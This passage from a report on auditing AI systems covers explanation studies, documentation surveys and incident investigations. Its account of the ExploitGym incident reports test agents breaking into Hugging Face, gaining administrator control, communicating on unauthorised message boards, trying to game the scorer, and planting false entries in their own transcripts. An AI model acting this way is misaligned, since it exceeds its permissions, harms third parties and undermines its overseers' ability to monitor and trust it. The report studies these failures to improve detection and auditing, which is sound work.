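The experiment that removed the activity is stronger evidence than the words alone because it shows the activity affected what the model did. According to Anthropic, suppressing the activity the lens identifies also impaired the model's complex reasoning but left ordinary conversation largely intact.

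But successful examples don't establish a detection rate. An auditor would also need to know how often "fake" appears in ordinary conversations and how many failures produce no such word. The words can also be ambiguous: "trick" might appear because the model is about to deceive someone, has detected signs of deception, or is processing text about a magician. The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. The activity it reads also plays little part in recalling simple facts, so the lens may show no sign of the error when a model gets someone's birthday wrong.

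The lens's advantage over reading the output probably depends on the failure. An auditor looking for a bug in code can ask the model to review it, which requires no internal access. The lens has a clearer advantage when the model is responding as if to a test but doesn't mention this in its outputs. Outside researchers can try the method on models with public weights, and *J-Space*, an explainer from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, works through a small example. For a closed model such as Astra, they would need the developer to give them access or run the analysis. A useful first trial would be the health questions where Astra's reasoning didn't show what had shifted its answers, because OpenAI's comparison already provides evidence of that influence.

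## Studies of whether explanations help people notice errors

Explanations such as heat maps, written reasoning and words read from a model's activations improve an audit only if they help people judge the system better. Researchers test this in controlled experiments. Participants see a system's outputs, some of them wrong, and decide whether to accept each one. Some participants, usually chosen at random, also see an explanation. The researchers then compare how often each group accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

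Overall accuracy can hide *over-reliance*, which means accepting outputs that are wrong. Here is a made-up example with 100 outputs:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that people accept | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs that people reject | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct judgements | 70% | 80% |

The explanations make people more accurate by persuading them to accept nearly everything, but people notice fewer than half as many errors as before.

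### Apartments and beer reviews

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To see who would correct the model's price, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model valued at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

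In the first experiment (1,250 participants), people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. The second experiment (750 participants) gave the same result. In the third (1,000 participants), people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth (800 participants), the difference returned, but only among people who weren't warned that the apartment was unusual. The warning improved people's estimates whether or not they saw the formula.

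Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd apartment because the formula gave them too many numbers to look at. The fourth experiment supports this explanation. But all four experiments tested laypeople with the same kind of model, so they don't show that formulas make errors harder to notice in general.

Other early studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in those studies the AI system would have done better alone. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and kept about 100 per condition after screening.

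On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the system was 84% accurate. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer highlighted reached 88%, which wasn't a significant difference. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the system's mistakes.

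### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

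People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the system. If so, an auditor who couldn't do the system's task may struggle to recognise its errors, no matter how they are explained.

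Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The 1,955 results from 420 papers showed a similar overall pattern (g = 0.53 and −0.35), but this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways.

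People who over-rely on a good AI system would also perform better than people working alone, so an overall improvement doesn't by itself show that they caught more of the AI's errors. This caution applies to *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), in which explanations improved the performance of 4,302 laypeople who classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal.

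### Explanations from language models

Language models can justify almost any answer in fluent prose. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

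Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Explanations they rated helpful |
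|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning made people more likely to accept right answers but not wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning persuaded people to accept answers whether or not they were right. People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

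Some errors in written reasoning are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to each read one passage of reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable and say whether it contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of passages with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound passages.

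Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models and found that missing steps were also the most common fault. Such omissions are a problem for monitoring written reasoning, since Bürger and colleagues found that models left out the influence of a patient's sex. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but hardly affected how much they said they trusted the system, so a survey about trust would have missed this effect.

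### Predicting what the system will do

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a system's outputs. *ConSim* (2025) describes a way to measure it in two stages. The person first studies examples of the system's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts its outputs for new inputs. The second stage leaves out explanations because they could give the output away. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the output is a number, researchers can instead measure how far the prediction is from the system's output, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices.

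Suppose that an auditor who can read X-rays predicts a pneumonia classifier's outputs for 40 new images. The classifier is right about 30 of them and wrong about 10, mostly because it relies on a hospital marker:

| Basis for the auditor's predictions | Right outputs predicted | Wrong outputs predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming the classifier is always right | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 75% |
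| Examples of its outputs | 27 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 72.5% |
| Examples, with explanations that mention the marker | 27 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 87.5% |

An auditor who assumes that the classifier is always right scores 75% but predicts none of its failures. Researchers who measure explicability should therefore report the score for wrong outputs separately.

They can also ask the person what the classifier would do if someone removed the marker. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this *counterfactual simulation*, because the person sees the original input and output, then predicts the effect of a change. This better tests whether the person has identified the cause, since someone could learn to predict failures at one hospital without knowing that the marker was responsible.

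Simulatability measures explicability better than satisfaction does, because researchers can check a person's prediction against what the system does. A person can be satisfied with a false explanation. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning the lowest ratings and the one-sided arguments the highest, although a different model had written those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

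However, people who can predict a system's outputs may not notice when it is wrong. People who saw a formula with only two features best predicted the apartment model's prices, but seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model's large error. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) therefore distinguishes simulatability from *verifiability*, which is how well a justification helps people judge whether a particular answer is correct. Auditors need verifiability to detect failures, and they also need simulatability to explain the failures they find.

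Because experiments with people are expensive, some researchers have language models make the predictions instead. According to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), these substitutes "can bypass explanations". For example, a language model might predict another model's answer by solving the problem itself, so its score would be poor evidence of whether the explanation would help a person.

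### When explanations are easy to check

According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone, because the explanations don't help the person verify the AI's answer. This suggests that an explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than doing the task again. If a system reports that a patient is allergic to penicillin and cites a page in a 300-page medical record, a nurse can check the claim in a minute. A heat map on an X-ray saves a radiologist much less work, because she still has to read the image to know whether the highlighted area shows disease.

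Even an easily checked explanation can leave errors undetected. Checking the page reference would expose an invented allergy, but if the system overlooks a real one, there is no reference to check. Errors can also go undetected because people don't check the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews studies that found that explanations with links to evidence can reduce over-reliance, although few people inspect the evidence.

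Explanations may work well for LSAT questions because readers can check an argument against the text. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations from a language model increased agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. The share of the AI's wrong answers that people overcame also rose, from 27.5% to 47.5%. People were 72.5% accurate, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

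Bansal and colleagues found the opposite for wrong answers to LSAT questions, using researcher-written explanations of at most two sentences. In the newer experiment, expert explanations also helped less than the language model's, so the benefit may depend on how much an explanation gives people to check.

Explanations can also help when they contradict themselves, because people can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. But only 3 of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those three may have differed from the others in other ways.

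### Whether trained auditors would do better

Most of these experiments used laypeople with little time. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review. An auditor may have weeks, and can compare thousands of outputs and test an explanation by changing the input. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that methods valuable for auditing and debugging don't automatically work as explanations for users. By the same reasoning, a method that fails with users may still help an auditor.

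The averages give this reply some support. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, although their 2024 analysis had found no significant difference between types of participant.

Direct evidence on professionals comes mostly from medicine, and much of it is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of its studies (15.7%). In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant.

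*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a clinical study of software that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, provides smaller but more favourable evidence. Wrong predictions reduced participants' average confidence by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without, but the standard errors were too large to establish a difference.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes an experiment in which people looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Explanations that people could verify encouraged them to check the image. But each image always came with the same AI recommendation, right or wrong, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a wrong recommendation from the difficulty of the image. Looking at the right part of an image also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

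These professionals judged individual cases, whereas an auditor looks for patterns of failure across many. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment was closer to an audit, and explanations didn't help its participants find a shortcut they hadn't been warned about.

More encouragingly, reading the formula helped the researchers in the apartment experiments predict where the model would fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were deliberately looking for a weakness, and they saw from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Seeing the formula, however, made participants less likely to correct the error when they priced that apartment.

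## Investigations of failures in deployed systems

In the experiments on explanations, researchers knew which answers were wrong and counted how many people noticed. When a system fails in use, someone has to notice without being told, and investigators have to work out the cause from whatever records exist. Four cases differ widely in who noticed the failure, how long it took, what revealed it and how much anyone could explain afterwards.

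### A sepsis model that hospitals had already adopted

In 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using a model from Epic, an American electronic health records company, to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019.

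The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

Outside researchers discovered this by comparing thousands of scores with later diagnoses. A doctor who responded to one alert at a time couldn't easily make that comparison, because some alerts were right and the patients whom the model missed produced no alerts to question. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that people rarely adopt a system at scale if it looks broken, so the failures that persist in ordinary work tend to be plausible ones.

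The hospital's stored scores and patient charts were enough to detect the failure but not to explain it fully. The model was proprietary, so the researchers couldn't trace its errors to a particular feature or training decision.

### Degraded answers that evaluations missed

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic explained why in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The models themselves hadn't changed, but three faults in the systems that run them overlapped:

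- From 5 August, some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.
- A misconfiguration on some servers made unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer could suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
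- A new method of selecting tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token.

Users noticed the decline first, but their early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations hadn't shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer can miss such mistakes even though users see them.

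The faults were also hard to explain because they produced different symptoms on different hardware at the same time. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems.

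Anthropic eventually identified specific faults and repaired them, which is good evidence that it found real causes. The share of requests sent to the wrong servers doesn't measure how much harm users experienced, because those requests didn't necessarily get worse answers.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands and using other software.) The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most used an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

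According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model sorted security data for significant signals, which together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries.

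OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to notice that something was wrong. OpenAI lists them in the technical report that it published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
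| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a service that agents had overloaded | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders stopped the test that day and found the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July |

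Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Responders knew about a message board on 27 June, but incident response leaders weren't aware of it, or of what the agents' communication meant, when they dealt with the next alert. An auditor who recorded only the time of the first alert would therefore get a misleadingly good picture of OpenAI's response. Auditors can learn more by recording separately when a signal appeared, when someone understood it and when someone stopped the activity.

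The alert on 19 July concerned actions that agents had taken inside OpenAI's own network, and these actions played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's responders discovered the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Neither company could have identified the whole chain of events from its own records.

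OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the system would have raised. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Under a new rule that addresses this, staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In Cen and Alur's terms, the rule reverses the presumption that applied on 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

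### What investigators inferred about motive

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

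OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the following evidence:

1. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.
2. The agents had already worked out the expected answers by another route. Their reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.
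3. They therefore looked for information about the scorer, and their messages expressed the hope that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would provide it.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. The scorer the agents expected didn't exist. OpenAI wasn't checking how the agents obtained their answers, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had. Someone who knew only the test's rules and what the agents downloaded would have had little reason to suspect this motive, because stealing benchmark data looks much the same whatever the purpose.

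The difference affects how to prevent a recurrence. Protecting the answers better might not have stopped agents that already had them, but removing impossible tasks could have reduced the pressure to cheat under either account.

The inference is well supported but not certain. Activity against Hugging Face fell after the agents found nothing useful about the scorer, which fits the explanation. But a large group of agents had also stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. At least one coordinating agent also pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's systems were involved in running the test, and nobody could determine why it considered this possible. Written reasoning can also leave out influences, as Bürger and colleagues found with medical diagnoses, but in this case the agents' messages and actions are consistent with their reasoning.

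Explaining why the models behaved this way requires evidence from their training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training progressed, and that training had rewarded some of them. Unauthorised communication stayed about equally common overall, but its more serious forms increased sharply. OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and supporting software it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise other systems fell to less than 1% of its original level. This suggests that the new setup partly fixes the problem, but it involved several safeguards at once, so the result doesn't show which cause mattered most.

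The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Wijk and colleagues investigated neither question, so the only account of the models' training comes from OpenAI.

### Gaps in the records

The full report from METR (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what the investigators could and couldn't check:

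| Record | Extent | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | About 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere; possible changes before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July |
| Transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions | About 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long | Sections lost when an agent's environment restarted; no exact times for most actions; some false entries |

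To estimate how much was missing, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of it. They had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

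The sample changed during the investigation. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can't show how many agents used the message board without attacking anyone. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the board, and some of these were already in the first set. The investigators then expanded and revised their report substantially.

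OpenAI and METR disagree about whether agents altered the evidence. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found clear evidence that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries, in which the recorded command or result wasn't the real one. METR's claim is more convincing because it includes a count and an example from the transcripts OpenAI supplied. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed some cases, and skilful falsification would be harder to spot. The agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

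The investigators couldn't read this much material themselves, so they relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make that agent's conduct seem more innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had presented some evidence misleadingly.

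Definitions affected the results too. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, but earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%. Finally, OpenAI chose the dates the investigators examined and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

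### Access to a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. The access happened eight days before the period covered by METR's investigation, so even a perfect reconstruction of that period would not have included it.

These two dates show that the developer didn't notice the failure for weeks. They don't show what signal revealed it, which records OpenAI used or why the agent accessed the files. In August, OpenAI was reviewing the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. Such a review can uncover activity that no alarm flagged at the time, but the dates don't show whether this one uncovered the failure.

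### How long detection took

The time to detection depends on which event counts as the start and whose discovery counts as the end:

| Failure and who noticed | Start | Discovery | Interval | What the dates rest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sepsis predictions, outside researchers | December 2018 or earlier | June 2021 | At least 2½ years to publication | First stays in the study and its publication date; the researchers knew the results sooner |
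| Degraded Claude answers, Anthropic | 5 August 2025 | Late August 2025 | About 3 weeks | Anthropic's dates for the first fault and the start of its investigation; users complained sooner |
| Agents' first confirmed internet access through an internal service, an OpenAI team | 26 May 2026 | About 26 May 2026 | Very short | OpenAI's logs and its approximate date for the team's observation |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July 2026 | Less than 3 days | OpenAI's logs and the date when Hugging Face cut off access |
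| Intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days | OpenAI's logs and the matching credentials |
| Access to the Medicare portal, OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | 44 to 74 days | The date of access and the month in which OpenAI learned of it |

The shortest interval in the table preceded the most serious failure, because OpenAI didn't stop the activity when a team first noticed it. The intervals also aren't directly comparable, because an intrusion leaves traces within minutes, but a hospital needs many patients with known outcomes before it can tell that a risk score performs badly.

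### What an audit trail must record

Investigators can reconstruct a failure only if someone kept the right records before it happened. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose an *audit trail*, which is a chronological record that connects technical changes with the people who approved them. It should have five properties:

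- It covers every stage from training data to use, including handovers between organisations.
- Each entry has a time and a place in the sequence.
- Nobody can change an entry without leaving evidence.
- Auditors with permission can search it.
- It includes decisions, such as approvals and exceptions, with the reasons for them.

In one invented example, a hospital uses NoteAssist, a language model that drafts doctors' notes and suggests follow-up care. After several months, the hospital notices delays in following up abnormal test results. To investigate, it needs to know which version of NoteAssist was running at each visit, with which prompts and settings, and when these changed. It also needs to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with few edits, and who approved the tool for wider use.

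Such records let an investigator test a suspected cause. Suppose the share of delayed follow-ups rises from 4% to 9% at one clinic after it receives a new prompt on 3 March. If the prompt caused the rise, a second clinic that receives it on 1 April should see a similar rise in April but not in March. Without the dates of both changes, the investigator can't make this prediction.

The audit trail has to begin before the system is in use. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording where the training data came from, how developers filtered them, the training settings and the evaluation results that justified release. An organisation that adapts someone else's model should record its exact version and where it was obtained. It should also keep versions of its prompts, document collections, tools and safety rules, and record who changed each one and when. Evaluation records should include what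 the tests didn't cover.

In the Claude case, a record of which server handled each request, and of each recent change to that server, would have made it easier to match complaints with faults. In the Hugging Face case, the trail should also include the decisions to continue the test on 27 June and to resume it on 7 July, with the information each decision-maker had. Without these records, investigators can see what the agents did but not why people allowed it to continue.

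Agents also need more detailed records because a single run can contain thousands of actions. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording the evidence behind each action, the system's uncertainty and the rule that authorised it. The time of each action is just as important, as METR's attempt to reconstruct the missing times shows.

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to link its entries. A *hash function* H turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if the text changes. Each new code depends on the new entry eᵢ and the previous code:

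hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 1,000 entries, the codes from 40 onwards no longer match. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate these codes, so the organisation should regularly send the latest code to a separate system that the agents can't reach. This precaution matters when an agent under test might gain administrator access.

Linking entries protects only what reaches the log. If an agent alters a command's output before the log records it, every code will match even though the record is false. A second record from an independent source, such as the network or the receiving server, can expose the discrepancy. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in roughly this way.

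More detailed logs also create risks, because they can contain patients' notes or private conversations. The limits on Anthropic's engineers protected users but slowed the investigation. Ojewale and colleagues provide software to show that audit trails are feasible, though their invented examples can't measure how much time a trail would save. (The EU's AI Act also requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.)

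### Causes spread over several components

An accurate test of the model alone can still miss the cause of a failure. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use *cascade* to mean the combined effects of a model and the components around it, such as prompts, databases, filters and other services. Different organisations often control these components, and each can usually inspect only its own.

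In their example, an employee writes to a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. From this information, another company's classifier labels the situation a crisis, which activates an intervention plan. The language model then writes a reply suited to someone in crisis, and a formal report is placed on the employee's file. A test of the language model would find nothing wrong with its reply, because the reply was appropriate for the information the model received.

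Testing each component separately doesn't solve the problem either. A chatbot with five optional components has 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, not counting different settings or the order in which the components run. Testing the whole chatbot can reveal a bad result but may not show which component caused it. Neumann and Singh therefore argue that audits should also examine how components interact. They make a conceptual argument and don't estimate how many failures such audits would catch, but the incidents support it.

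Anthropic's three faults were in the routing, the server settings and the software for the chips. Testing the same Claude model on a correctly configured server would not have revealed them. The sepsis model's usefulness depended on the hospital's patients, the alert threshold and what doctors already knew when an alert arrived. In the Hugging Face incident, the causes included impossible tasks, a persistent model, a shared service with security flaws and messages from other agents. An agent working alone on a solvable task would have had little reason to join an attack and even less opportunity.

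The effects can also outlast the run that produced them. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access. A test that starts each agent in a fresh environment can't reveal this kind of failure.

### Failures missing from the record

These cases are known because somebody noticed them. Suppose 100 failures occur, people notice 40 of them, and half of those take ten days or less to detect. The median time to detection in incident reports would be ten days. But 60 failures were never noticed, so more than half of all failures went undetected for more than ten days. Collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't correct this error.

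For the same reason, incident reports can't provide a detection rate. They rarely provide a false-alarm rate either, since organisations have little reason to publish an alert that turned out to be harmless. Published reports are also a biased sample, because a failure is much less likely to become public if it affects nobody outside the company or affects people who don't realise it. The cases here became public because outside researchers exposed the sepsis model's weakness, users complained about Claude, and Hugging Face announced its own intrusion.

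An auditor can reduce this gap by checking a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm. If the auditor finds no failures in 500 such cases, the failure rate among all cases that raised no alarm is probably below about 0.6%, provided the auditor would recognise a failure.

Two independent reviews of the same cases can also give a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose that one review finds 30 failures, another finds 20 and 12 appear in both. The second review found 12 of the first review's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all failures, its 20 suggest a total of 20/0.4 = 50. Together the reviews found 38, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. This assumes that the failures one review finds are no easier than the rest for the other to find. If both reviews rely on similar monitors, they will tend to find the same obvious failures and miss the same subtle ones,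 and the estimate will be too low.

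## Surveys of what developers document

Logs record what a deployed system did, but an investigator also needs to know what the developer built it to do, what data went into it and how it was tested. For example, researchers who examined Epic's sepsis model found that it performed worse than Epic had reported. Without Epic's figures, they could still have shown that the model was weak, but not that it performed worse than Epic claimed.

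Several surveys measure how often developers publish such information. They do not measure whether publishing it makes failures easier to detect or explain.

### Four kinds of document

Developers and evaluators mainly use four kinds of document. The last two columns show what each could have contained for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network:

| Document | Usual contents | Entry that could help detect a failure | Entry that could help explain one |
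|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended use, results for different groups, known limits | A separate AUC for each hospital | A warning that the network can recognise the hospital |
| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it | A note that only two hospital systems supplied the images | The very different pneumonia rates at those hospitals |
| System card | Tests of the model together with its filters and tools, and incidents before release | The share of patients missed at the alert threshold in use | A case where the image archive had inverted an image's colours |
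| Evaluation report | What particular evaluators tested, how, and with what access | A note that nobody tested images from a third hospital | The effect of swapping markers between images |

Auditors can also learn from these documents which methods to avoid. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's written reasoning was often less informative than its predecessor's, so an auditor would know not to rely on reading it.

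In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt separates three questions that people often confuse. Interpretability is about how a model works or produced an output. Transparency is about how people designed, tested and governed the system. Traceability is about the evidence someone needs to investigate its behaviour. Most of the documents above provide transparency in Mittelstadt's sense, but they contribute to epistemic transparency only if someone can use them to find or explain a failure.

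### Gaps in model cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 74,970 models that developers had shared on Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched the cards for keywords to identify their sections:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
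|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they had trained a model than how well it worked or where it might fail. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic and found results in 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all model cards. They found sentences about the model's own limits in 27.2% of limitations sections, or about 5% of all cards. These figures may be somewhat low, because a keyword search can miss information under an unusual heading.

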